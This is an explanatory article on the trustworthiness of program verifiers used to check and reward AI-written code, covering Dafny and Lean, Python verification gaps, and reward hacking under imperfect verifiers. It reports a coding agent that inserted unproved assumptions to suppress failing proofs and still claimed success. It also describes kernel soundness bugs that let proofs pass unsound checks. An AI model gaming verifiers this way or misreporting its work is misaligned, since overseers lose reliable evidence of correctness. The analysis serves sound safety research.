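# How far automated program verifiers can be trusted to check AI-written code

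## What a program verifier checks and what "verified" means

An automated program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and under which conditions. Testing runs the program on some inputs, so it misses faults that appear only on other inputs. A verifier translates the program text and the specification into logical claims, without running the program, and passes these claims to a second program that tries to prove them.

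*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces program verification back to Alan Turing and says that little real software is verified because verification takes much more labour than programming. Language models can reduce that labour because they can write proofs as well as programs, but they also write code faster than people can review it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, presents verification as a remedy, since people need to review only the specification if a machine checks the code against it. Philipp also warns that a verifier's verdict "deserves less trust than it receives".

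### A search routine, from source text to solver

Linear search goes through a list from the front until it finds a given value. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* to show the parts of a verified program. The version below adapts their example and adds a precondition. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, n: int, key: int) returns (i: int)
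  requires 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures 0 <= i <= n
  ensures i < n ==> a[i] == key
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
{
  i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && (forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key)
  {
    if a[i] == key { return; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must make true before the call. The number of elements to search, `n`, may not be negative or exceed the length of the array. The three `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold whenever the method returns (`==>` means "implies"). They require that the result `i` is between 0 and `n`, that the key is at position `i` if `i` is less than `n`, and that the key is not at any position before `i`. So `i` is the first position of the key, or `n` if the key is absent.

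A verifier needs the `invariant` line because it cannot step through a loop one iteration at a time when the number of iterations depends on the input. *Practice*, a set of University of Washington course notes, describes the standard solution. The verifier first checks that the invariant holds when execution reaches the loop. It then discards everything it has established about the variables the loop changes, assumes only the invariant, and checks that the invariant holds again after one iteration. These checks prove by induction that the invariant holds after every iteration. Once the loop ends, the verifier can use the invariant and the fact that the loop condition is false.

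From this the verifier derives its proof obligations, each of them one logical claim that must hold for the program to meet its specification. It works backwards through the code, and an assignment becomes a substitution: for `x` to equal 6 after `x := x + 1`, `x` must equal 5 before it. For the search routine the obligations come to these:

| Obligation | Given | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
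| Entry | the precondition | the invariant with 0 in place of `i` |
| Safe access | precondition, invariant, `i < n` | `i` is a valid position in the array |
| Early return | invariant, `i < n`, `a[i] == key` | all three postconditions |
| Preservation | invariant, `i < n`, `a[i] != key` | the invariant with `i + 1` in place of `i` |
| Loop exit | invariant, `i >= n` | all three postconditions |
| Termination | invariant, `i < n` | `n - i` is above zero and shrinks with each round |

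Any verified code that calls `Find` adds one more, namely that the `n` it passes satisfies the precondition.

Most verifiers send their obligations to an SMT solver, an automatic logic engine that handles integers, arrays and similar objects. Dafny uses one called Z3. For each obligation, the solver searches for a counterexample, meaning values that make everything in the "given" column true and the conclusion false. A counterexample to preservation would need either `i + 1 > n`, which contradicts `i < n` for whole numbers, or some position `k` below `i + 1` that holds the key. The invariant rules out any such `k` below `i`, and the test `a[i] != key` rules out `k` equal to `i`. No counterexample exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". When every obligation gets that result, the verifier reports "verified".

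The University of Washington's *Theory*, a companion set of notes, describes two other possible answers. "Satisfiable" comes with concrete values that break the claim. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer, typically because the formula required too much computation. Deleting the precondition from `Find` introduces a real fault, and the entry obligation fails with a value such as `n = -1`. Changing the loop condition to `i <= n` introduces another, and the safe-access obligation fails where `i` equals the array's length.

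If we delete the second half of the invariant and leave the program unchanged, the search still works, but the loop-exit obligation fails. The solver finds a counterexample with `n = 1`, `i = 1` and the key at position 0. No run ever reaches that state, because the routine would already have returned. The University of Washington notes show the same effect with a loop that correctly adds up the numbers from 0 to 5. When the invariant leaves out the sum, the solver finds a counterexample with a total of 16, although every real run gives 15.

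### Three outcomes and what they are worth

A verifier can report "verified", report a violation, or end with no answer because it times out, runs out of memory or meets a language feature it does not support. A reported violation in a program that has none is a false alarm. In practice, an error message may mean only that the proof failed. The Dafny tutorial gives two main causes for an error message, a specification inconsistent with the code and a proof beyond the tool's powers, and says that telling them apart can be difficult. A related tool's message, shown in Viper's *Loop Invariants*, allows for either cause: "Postcondition might not hold."

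A verifier is sound if every program it reports as verified satisfies its specification. An unsound verifier can report "verified" for a program that violates its specification, and each such verdict is a wrong proof. A verifier is complete if it verifies every program that satisfies its specification. Incompleteness, as in the summing loop above, requires extra time and annotation. A wrong proof is worse because nobody has a reason to check the program again.

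Soundness also covers only the property checked. In an exercise from *Theory*, the University of Washington course's chapter on proof theory, a program that loops forever and then asserts something false passes every check, because the checks cover only runs that end and this program has none. Dafny prevents this by also requiring a proof of termination.

No automatic, sound tool can reach a definite verdict on every program. If one could, we could take any program P and write a new program that runs P and then violates an assertion. The assertion fails exactly when P halts, so the tool's verdict on the new program would settle whether P halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can settle this for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*,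 prove a version of it for program verifiers specifically. Lecture slides by Oh (2024), in *AAA616*, present the resulting trade-off between soundness, completeness and automation.

The theorem means that any sound tool must sometimes raise false alarms, fail to answer or need human help. It doesn't make wrong proofs unavoidable, since a verifier that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound, so wrong proofs must have another cause.

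### Four families of tools

Deductive verifiers work as in the search example. Somebody writes the specification and the invariants, the tool derives the obligations, and a solver checks them. Dafny has its own language, Verus handles programs in Rust, and Nagini handles annotated Python. These tools usually check one function at a time. When Dafny verifies a caller, for example, it uses only the called method's pre- and postconditions, not its body. This keeps the obligations small, and the proof holds however many times a loop runs. The drawback is the annotation work, which Ma and colleagues call the bottleneck in practice.

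Bounded model checkers don't need loop invariants. They replace a loop with a fixed number, *k*, of copies of its body and examine every path through the copies. They don't check runs that need more than *k* iterations. If no run does, the check is a full proof. In *Practice*, a University of Washington course exercise on loop unrolling, a summing loop takes an input of at most 5, so *k* = 5 covers every run. Without that limit on the input, no value of *k* would. CBMC, a widely used checker for C, adds an assertion after the last copy to test whether any run needs more iterations. Anyone who relies on a "verified" result from a bounded model checker has to find out whether it covers every run or only those within the bound.

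An abstract interpreter replaces exact values with a coarser description, such as the lowest and highest value that each variable can take, and computes a description that covers every possible run. For a search through an array of exactly 100 elements, it would find without annotations that `i` stays between 0 and 99 inside the loop, so the array access is safe. But ranges cannot express that the key is absent from the first `i` positions, and they can also include values that the variable never takes. A variable that is always either −1 or 1 has the range −1 to 1, which includes 0, so the tool raises a false alarm if the program divides by it. Abstract interpreters suit simple properties of large programs.

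Users of proof assistants such as Lean don't have to trust the process that finds a proof. A person or a language model writes the proof, often with the help of automation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a bad step even if a bug in the automation produced it. The tradeoff is that the proofs are longer and harder to write. Bursuc and colleagues gave formal specifications to language models from 2025 and had them write both the code and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so only part of the gap comes from the tools.

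### Five ways in which verified code can be wrong

The trusted base of a verdict is everything that must be correct for "verified" to be true of the running program. It includes more than the verifier, and a failure can come from five places.

The tool itself may have a defect. Philipp reports dozens of known soundness bugs in Z3 alone, and Philipp's own project found soundness defects in five solvers, including Z3, and in three programs for checking proofs. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is hard to notice because the answer comes with no values to inspect. Philipp therefore requires a witness for each solver answer, which is a machine-readable justification that a second tool can check. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages passed this check. The packages were the project's own example programs and its three checkers, so the result is weak evidence about how often Z3 gives wrong answers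 on other code.

Even small kernels can have soundness bugs. Lean's maintainers fixed two within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down its severity because anyone with enough access to exploit it could already use cruder attacks. The second was worse, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) concedes that a malicious proof could use it to establish any statement, even under `comparator`, the procedure Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. `comparator` can run several independently written kernels side by side. One of these, nanoda, did not share the second Lean bug but had a different one at about the same time. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and the one in nanoda.

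A modelling gap is a difference between how the verifier represents a language or library and how that language or library actually behaves. The teaching tool in the University of Washington notes accepts a subset of Python but treats every number as a 32-bit integer. It reports a fault in an absolute-value function at −2,147,483,648, whose negation does not fit into 32 bits. Python integers have no size limit, so this is a false alarm. The same gap can also hide real errors, because a claim that a total never exceeds 2,147,483,647 holds in the model but can fail in Python. Far more careful work can have gaps too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof, written with AI agents, about the compiled bytes of a small operating system. The project found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the formal processor model that the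 proof relies on.

A weak specification is one that a program can satisfy without doing what was wanted. Without its third postcondition, `Find` could return `n` without looking at the array and still pass. If only the second were missing, it could always return 0. The Dafny tutorial has a similar example, an absolute-value method that only has to return a number of at least zero and always returns zero. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful with trivial solutions of this kind. Some came from faulty machine translation and others from incomplete specifications that people had written. An overly strict precondition has a similar effect because it excludes the difficult inputs. In all these cases the verifier works correctly, and only someone who knows the program's purpose can see the problem. *The Prover Is the Judge*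 (2026), which reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved, lists a correct proof of a wrong specification among the remaining risks and gives human review as the defence.

Verifiers also let the programmer write assumptions, which are statements in the program text that the verifier accepts as true without proof. Assumptions have legitimate uses, such as describing a sensor or a library that nobody has verified. But everything after an assumption depends on it, and any conclusion follows from a false one. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still reported success, and an academic project whose model learned to do much the same. Preconditions carry a similar but smaller risk. Course notes from the University of Toronto describe them as sometimes acceptable for functions private to a module,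 where the verifier checks every call, and more doubtful for public functions.

The last place is code outside the proof. *lean-zip* is a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tested it on malformed inputs, in about 105 million runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. It also found a way to crash the part of *lean-zip* that reads archive files, for which nobody had written any proofs. These results suggest that verification works well where people apply it. The compiler can also be outside the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* notes that its proofs cover the source text, while the compiler that produces the machine code is unverified.

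### Why Python is hard to model

Of the five, the modelling gap matters most for Python. In Dafny, the declarations guarantee that `a[i] == key` compares two integers. In Python, `a` may be a list, a dictionary or an object of a programmer-defined class, and the objects' classes determine at run time what the square brackets and the `==` do, so the comparison can run arbitrary code. Even for a plain list, an index of −1 is legal and means the last element.

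Objects in Python can change, and several names can refer to the same object. If another part of the program holds a reference to the list, it may change elements that the loop has already passed and make the invariant about "no earlier position" false. A verifier has to track which parts of the program may change which objects, or assume that no such changes happen. Programs can also replace methods and module functions while running, so a function's source code is not enough to determine what a call to it will do.

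Much of the library code that Python programs use for numerical work is compiled C, C++ or Fortran, with no Python source for a verifier to translate. The verifier instead needs a handwritten description of each such function, and an error in a description affects every proof that uses it.

Tool builders respond by restricting the language, requiring type declarations, or accepting assumptions. Another approach is to verify a simpler program in place of the real one. SWE-Proof, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues use, takes 500 repair tasks from widely used Python projects and pairs each with a separate Python program that captures the required behaviour in a form Nagini can check. The specifications have a median length of 117 lines. A proof about such a program applies to the project's own code only as far as the two behave the same way.

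### Gate, filter and reward

Developers use a verifier's verdicts to oversee AI-written code in three ways. The most direct is as a gate, where code enters a project only if the verifier accepts it. In Philipp's system, a person reviews the specifications but nobody reviews the generated code or proofs, so the system relies mainly on the verifier to catch faults. A wrong proof lets a faulty program through. The damage is limited to that program and whatever depends on it, and ordinary testing may still expose the fault.

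A verifier's verdicts can also be used to filter training data. A model writes many programs, and only those the verifier proves become examples for further training. Wrong proofs let faulty programs into the training data. False alarms and missing answers also make the data worse, because they remove good programs and bias it towards code that is easy to verify.

The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the verifier reliably marks some kind of faulty program "verified", training will strengthen the model's habit of writing it. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking can exploit all five weaknesses. The easiest to find are probably the weak specification and the unproved assumption, which require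 no bug in the tool.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that agents which must get past a formal tool during training will break the tool if it is not robust. The agents that assumed what they had to prove already give this claim some support. The paper also predicts that a model trained to defeat both Lean's kernel and its monitors could probably fool many people too.

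## How small error rates grow when code is selected by a verdict

A gate, a training filter and a reward all select for programs that a verifier accepts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for a task, and 600 meet the specification. The verifier proves 70% of the correct programs and raises a false alarm or gives no answer on the rest. It accepts 1% of the 400 wrong programs. So 420 correct programs and 4 wrong ones pass, and about 0.9% of the accepted programs are wrong.

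To cover other cases, let *p* be the share of correct programs among the candidates, *a* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and *t* the chance that it accepts a correct one. Then:

```
wrong share among accepted = (1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + pt)
```

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for a model that generates answers until a checker accepts one. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

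| Case | *p* | *t* | *a* | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| Verifier accepts more wrong programs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Model rarely solves the task | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 21% |
| Verifier proves few correct programs | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6% |
| Verifier proves no correct program | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

The ratio of wrong to correct programs among the accepted ones is (1 − *p*)/*p* times *a*/*t*. The first factor depends on the model and the task, and the second on how well the verifier separates wrong programs from correct ones. A low *t* raises the ratio even though rejecting a correct program involves no wrong proof, because fewer correct programs are accepted while the number of accepted wrong ones stays the same.

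The value of *a* also depends on what counts as wrong code. If it means code that violates its specification, only incorrect proofs contribute to *a*. If it means code that doesn't do what somebody wanted, weak specifications contribute too, and *a* can be large even for a sound tool.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, accepted programs that passed a small set of ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set on them. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the small set. For some of them, the share was so high that no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

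### Why *a* can rise while the tool stays the same

The verifier determines which wrong programs it accepts, but *a* also depends on how often the model writes those programs, so *a* changes when the model's mistakes change.

Suppose that, among the same 1,000 programs, each round of training doubles the weight of every accepted program relative to every rejected one. At the start, the verifier accepts 4 of the 400 wrong programs. After five rounds those 4 have a weight of 128, against 396 for the other wrong programs, so *a* has risen from 1% to 24%. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones is still 0.9%, because the weight of the accepted correct programs has grown by the same factor. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if training maximises a yes-or-no reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible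 result is the original model's output filtered by the checker.

In practice, training may not keep accepted programs in their original proportions, because it strengthens general habits more than individual programs. A model that tries to solve each task properly is rewarded only when its program is correct and the proof goes through, which happens 42% of the time in the starting case. A habit that gets wrong programs past the verifier on almost every task is rewarded almost every time. Even if that habit starts out rare, it can grow faster than genuine attempts, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong then rises.

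Common training methods also give the most weight to successes on hard tasks, where a larger share of the successes are wrong proofs. These methods generate a group of attempts at a task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 8 of 16 attempts, each accepted one gets a weight of 1. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets a weight of about 3.9. Budianu and Bejar's *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* points to a stronger version of the problem in a newer method, which weights each success by the number of failures divided by the number of successes. A lone success among 16 attempts would get a weight of 15, even if the checker had accepted it by mistake.

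*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that *a* rose during training on arithmetic problems. The checker wrongly accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, although the checker had not changed.

Search can have the same effect without any training. An agent that reads the verifier's error messages and edits its program until they disappear is searching for a program that passes, and some programs that pass are wrong.

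### Repeated tries

If a model submits *n* wrong programs and each has an independent chance *a* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. With *a* = 0.01, this is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

A deterministic verifier, however, gives the same wrong program the same verdict every time, so resubmitting it creates no new chance of acceptance. In their training runs, Ma and colleagues cache verdicts and reuse them for identical programs within the same step. The *n* in the formula therefore has to count distinct programs, and trivial variants of one program may add little to the chance of a wrong acceptance.

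For distinct programs, the formula is correct if each one is drawn independently at random from the wrong programs the model tends to write for that task. Using an average of *a* over many tasks can overstate the risk. If *a* is 0.02 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, its average is 0.01, which gives a 63% chance of a wrong acceptance after 100 tries, but the true chance averages 43%. The formula also fails for an agent that uses each rejection to write its next program, because its chance of a wrong acceptance may rise with every try, or it may keep repeating the same mistake.

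Most systems stop at the first program the verifier accepts. If the tries on a single task are independent random draws, a program accepted on the fiftieth try is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. Across many tasks, however, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of tries, because easy tasks finish early and later tries go to hard ones, where correct programs are rarer.

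Suppose a model is given 1,000 tasks, and its programs are correct 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. With *t* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.01, the first try produces about 327 accepted programs, of which 1.6% are wrong. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, 21% of the accepted programs are wrong. Nearly all the wrong programs come from the hard tasks, which take an average of 42 tries each.

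Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment, where the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4. With these values, an accepted program is worth having only if its chance of being wrong is below one in five. For all four models they tested, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even when computation was free.

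Their checkers were small test suites, which accept far more wrong programs than a program verifier should. They treat proof checkers as free of this error, and a verifier with *a* = 0 would allow unlimited retries. If *a* is small but above zero, more retries are safe, but on tasks the model almost never solves, most accepted programs are still wrong.

### What a timeout is worth

A program verifier can also end without an answer, and someone has to decide how to count that. Suppose in the starting case the verifier times out on 20% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones. If timeouts count as rejections, *t* stays at 0.7, *a* at 0.01 and the wrong share at 0.9%. If they count as acceptances, *t* rises to 0.9, but *a* rises to 0.11 and the wrong share to 7.5%.

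Training would make the second policy much worse. A model could earn the reward with any program that the solver cannot analyse in time, so even a sound verifier would reward wrong programs.

Counting timeouts as rejections avoids this. Ma and colleagues do this with limits of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, which takes longer to start up and translate the program. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark that grades coding agents with tests, gives no reward when grading exceeds its time limit, so that an agent cannot pass by preventing the tests from finishing.

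This policy rewards programs that are easy to prove. A model may learn to write simpler code and better invariants, but it may also learn to avoid efficient algorithms or language features that the verifier handles badly. Stroebl and colleagues consider rejected correct programs a smaller problem than accepted wrong ones, because a model can generate more programs until a correct one passes. They note an exception when the checker rejects every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It could happen with program verifiers, because a task may require a feature that the tool does not support. Then *t* is zero, and any reward the model earns on that task comes from a wrong proof.

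A third policy is to leave timeouts out of the training data. A timeout then earns no reward, but it is still better than a rejection, because training discourages only the rejected programs. A model that cannot solve a task would therefore drift towards programs that make the verifier time out.

### What a second verifier adds

Requiring two verifiers to accept a program can reduce *a*. If their errors are independent, their chances of accepting it multiply. Two verifiers that each have *a* = 0.01 and *t* = 0.7 together have *a* = 0.0001 and *t* = 0.49. A model drawing wrong programs at random would need 10,000 on average for both verifiers to accept one, compared with 100 for a single verifier.

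The benefit shrinks quickly if the errors overlap. The table keeps *p* at 0.6 and varies how many of the first verifier's wrong proofs the second one repeats.

| Rule | *a* | *t* | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.01% |
| Both must accept, second repeats half | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Both must accept, second repeats all | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.3% |

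In the last row, two verifiers do worse than one because the second removes some correct programs but no wrong ones. A second verifier helps only if it is more likely to reject a program the first wrongly accepted than one the first correctly accepted.

Two different verifiers may share a solver, a translation step or a description of a library function, and then they share its errors. They also normally share the specification, so neither can detect that it is too weak. Even if few wrong programs pass both verifiers at first, training may make them more common, because they are the only wrong programs that get rewarded. Ramana Kumar's Lean proof got past two kernels with different bugs, which shows that passing both checks can be misleading even when the checkers' errors are unrelated.

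### When a proxy reward can be hacked

The calculations so far assume particular error rates. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) take a more general approach, comparing the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, which measures what people want. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, and for a language model it amounts to the probability of each possible output. The two rewards are "hackable" if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward.

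Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the opposite way. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking of two options, provided each option is a fixed set of rooms to clean.

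This changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the second proxy and 2 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, and doing nothing the rest of the time, scores 1.2 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If all stochastic policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same holds if the set is restricted to policies that score nearly the maximum or to policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

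The theorem implies that even a sound verifier gives a hackable reward. A model that always writes correct programs the verifier cannot prove would get a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A second model that writes a provable correct program half the time and a wrong one otherwise would get 0.5 on both. Training that moved from the first model to the second would raise the proxy reward and produce worse code.

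But soundness limits the damage, because every program a sound verifier accepts meets the specification. If it accepts 95% of a model's programs, at least 95% are correct. With an unsound verifier, a model could in principle have every program accepted and every program wrong. The definition of hackability does not distinguish between these two cases, although the difference matters a lot to anyone who uses the code.

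The theorem covers finite environments, which include writing a program of limited length one token at a time. Its assumption about policies fits less well, because it requires a set of policies that can vary slightly in every direction, and a network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some of the possible distributions over programs. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such restricted sets with and without hackable rewards, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the reward is hackable for any particular model. They also stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the bad policy.

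*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the policy it started from. By this definition, reducing wrong programs from 40% to 22% is not reward hacking, even though 22% would be unacceptable for most software.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Some theories of training with faulty checkers reach much more optimistic conclusions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker as a noisy channel that randomly flips the true reward of 0 or 1. In the notation above, the probability of a flip is *a* for wrong answers and 1 − *t* for correct ones.

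If the checker accepts correct answers at a known rate *t* and wrong answers at a known rate *a*, the reward can be rescaled so that the errors cancel on average. The rescaled reward is (*v* − *a*)/(*t* − *a*), where *v* is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A correct answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. The first of the two corrections by Cai and colleagues removes the bias from the reward in this sense. The second needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking rejections. Both corrections improved results on mathematics problems.

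Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that training can succeed even without a correction. They derive an equation for the share *b* of wrong answers that a model gives to a question:

```
rate of change of b = −η × (t − a)/σ × b²(1 − b)²
```

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *t* is greater than *a*, the right-hand side is negative and wrong answers die out, so errors slow the learning but don't change the final result. If *a* is greater than *t*, wrong answers take over. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* casts doubt on the prediction that errors only slow the learning in the first case, even when the errors are artificial and random, since a gap in accuracy remained after a substantial increase in computation.

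With *t* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, the selection formula gives a filter whose passing programs are 22% wrong, while the equation predicts that training eventually removes all wrong programs. The results differ because random errors average out during training. If the checker makes a fresh random decision each time, a wrong program that the model writes repeatedly earns an average reward of 0.3 and a correct one earns 0.7, so training favors the correct one.

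A deterministic program verifier, however, gives the same verdict every time. A wrong program that it accepts always earns 1, exactly like a correct program that it can prove, so more training will not separate them. The rescaling doesn't help, because with *t* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.01 it raises the reward for every accepted program, right or wrong, to about 1.43. Rechecking rejections doesn't help either, because the dangerous errors are among the acceptances.

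Egashira and colleagues also distinguish random errors, whose rates stay constant during training, from systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They list static code checkers among the tools that may err systematically. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to drift, but their equation then gives only the current direction of learning, which reverses if training pushes *a* above *t*.

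The random model fits one kind of verifier error, the timeout, reasonably well. A proof that takes about as long as the time limit may succeed on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. These errors mostly affect correct programs, so adjusting for wrongly rejected answers could be useful.

### Whether a fixed reward can stay adequate

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the developers of the Qwen language models, argues more broadly that no fixed reward for coding stays effective as models improve. Any checker only approximates what people want, because people cannot state all their expectations in advance. Training then pushes the model towards cases where the checker's measure differs from what people want. The paper calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training on an imperfect objective and concludes that developers must keep improving the checker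 along with the model.

The evidence comes from rewards based on tests, scoring guides, user feedback and AI evaluators, not program verifiers. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model reached its solutions on three versions of a software repair benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. This shows that improving a reward system can make a large difference, but not that every fixed reward must fail.

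Part of the problem in those experiments was that the model retrieved existing solutions. In one analysis, attempts in which it did so succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. With a program verifier, such copying would still matter for training, because the model would learn to copy instead of to program. But the verdict on the code would be correct, since a copied program that a sound verifier accepts still meets its specification.

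*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem on the limits of program analysis. But the theorem applies equally to fixed checkers and to checkers that developers keep improving, so it is not a reason to prefer the latter.

The argument about intentions is stronger, because it applies to every specification that people write. A more capable model may satisfy a specification in ways its writers never considered, and then somebody has to revise the specification. For the same reason, people have to repair defects in the verifier and gaps in how it represents the programming language. But if the verifier is sound and the specification is right, a more capable model cannot produce a wrong program that passes, so that part of the reward can stay fixed.

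## What the makers of Python verifiers document about their gaps

A verifier accepts some wrong Python programs because its model of Python differs from Python. Developers list many of the differences in papers, manuals and lists of known limitations. These documents describe kinds of program that a tool misjudges, but they give no error rate, which would also depend on how often a language model writes such programs. They also omit gaps that nobody has noticed yet, so a list may be long only because the developers searched thoroughly.

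### ESBMC-Python, from source text to solver formula

ESBMC is a bounded model checker for C, Python and several other languages. According to its project page, it is derived from a 2008 version of CBMC. Farias, Menezes and colleagues (2024) describe its Python front end in *ESBMC-Python*.

ESBMC's front end first runs Python's own parser on each file, including imported modules, and saves the resulting syntax trees. ESBMC's *Overview* presents this as the design's main advantage, because the tree matches the language exactly. Little can go wrong at this step, but the tree records only how the program is written, so an addition looks the same whether the operands are numbers, strings or objects that define their own addition.

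Next, the front end gives every variable a type, using the programmer's annotations where they exist and otherwise inferring types from the code. Under the rules shown in slides by ESBMC (2024), `x = 10` makes `x` an integer, and `y = x` then makes `y` an integer too. Python itself does not fix types, so a variable can hold a number on one line and a string on the next, and annotations have no effect when the program runs.

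The first example in *Usage*, ESBMC's manual page for Python, shows how this can affect a verdict. The program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and stores them in variables annotated as integers. If the first is zero, it divides 42 by the second. ESBMC reports a division by zero with values of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷⁷, because it converts both to the integer 0. Python doesn't convert them, so the first value is not zero and the program never reaches the division. To reproduce the crash, the manual adds two integer conversions to the program. Without them, the program crashes only if the generator returns exactly 0 twice in a row.

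The counterexample is therefore spurious, and the same gap can also hide faults. A claim that the second variable is always zero would hold in ESBMC's model but fail in almost every real run. The optional `--strict-types` setting checks function call arguments against their annotations.

In the third step, the front end turns the typed tree into a "GOTO program", which contains little more than assignments, jumps, assumptions and assertions. Farias and colleagues had to express classes in these terms because ESBMC was not built for object-oriented code. When a program calls an inherited method, the converter searches the base classes to decide which method to call, but Python decides this while the program runs, and by then the program may have replaced the method. Handwritten models also stand in for library functions. ESBMC's *Creating a Frontend* adds that the GOTO language has no fixed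 grammar and that no central component translates syntax trees into it, so reviewers have no single definition to check the translation against.

Finally, ESBMC executes the GOTO program with symbols in place of unknown inputs and passes the solver the formula *C* ∧ ¬*P*, where *C* describes the possible runs and *P* is the property. Farias and colleagues illustrate this with a factorial function whose input lies between 1 and 5, and the false claim that the result is never 120. *C* then contains the five possible results, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120. The solver satisfies the formula with an input of 5, so ESBMC reports a violation. This step can leave out iterations beyond the loop bound and integers beyond a certain size.

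### Integers of limited size

Python's integers can grow without limit, but ESBMC appears to give them a fixed width. Its counterexample for the factorial program prints the input as 32 binary digits, or bits. Farias and colleagues also list arithmetic overflow among the errors the tool detects in Python, although ordinary Python integers cannot overflow. ESBMC's general *Usage* page shows a Python run encoded in bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed number of bits. ESBMC's index of theory pages lists bit-vectors as the default and an integer encoding as the alternative.

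With 32-bit integers, a check of "all" integers covers only about 4.3 billion values, which can cause both false alarms and wrong proofs, as in the University of Washington's teaching tool. ESBMC's *Limitations*, the developers' list of gaps in the Python front end, has no entry on integer size, even though this gap is visible in the tool's own output.

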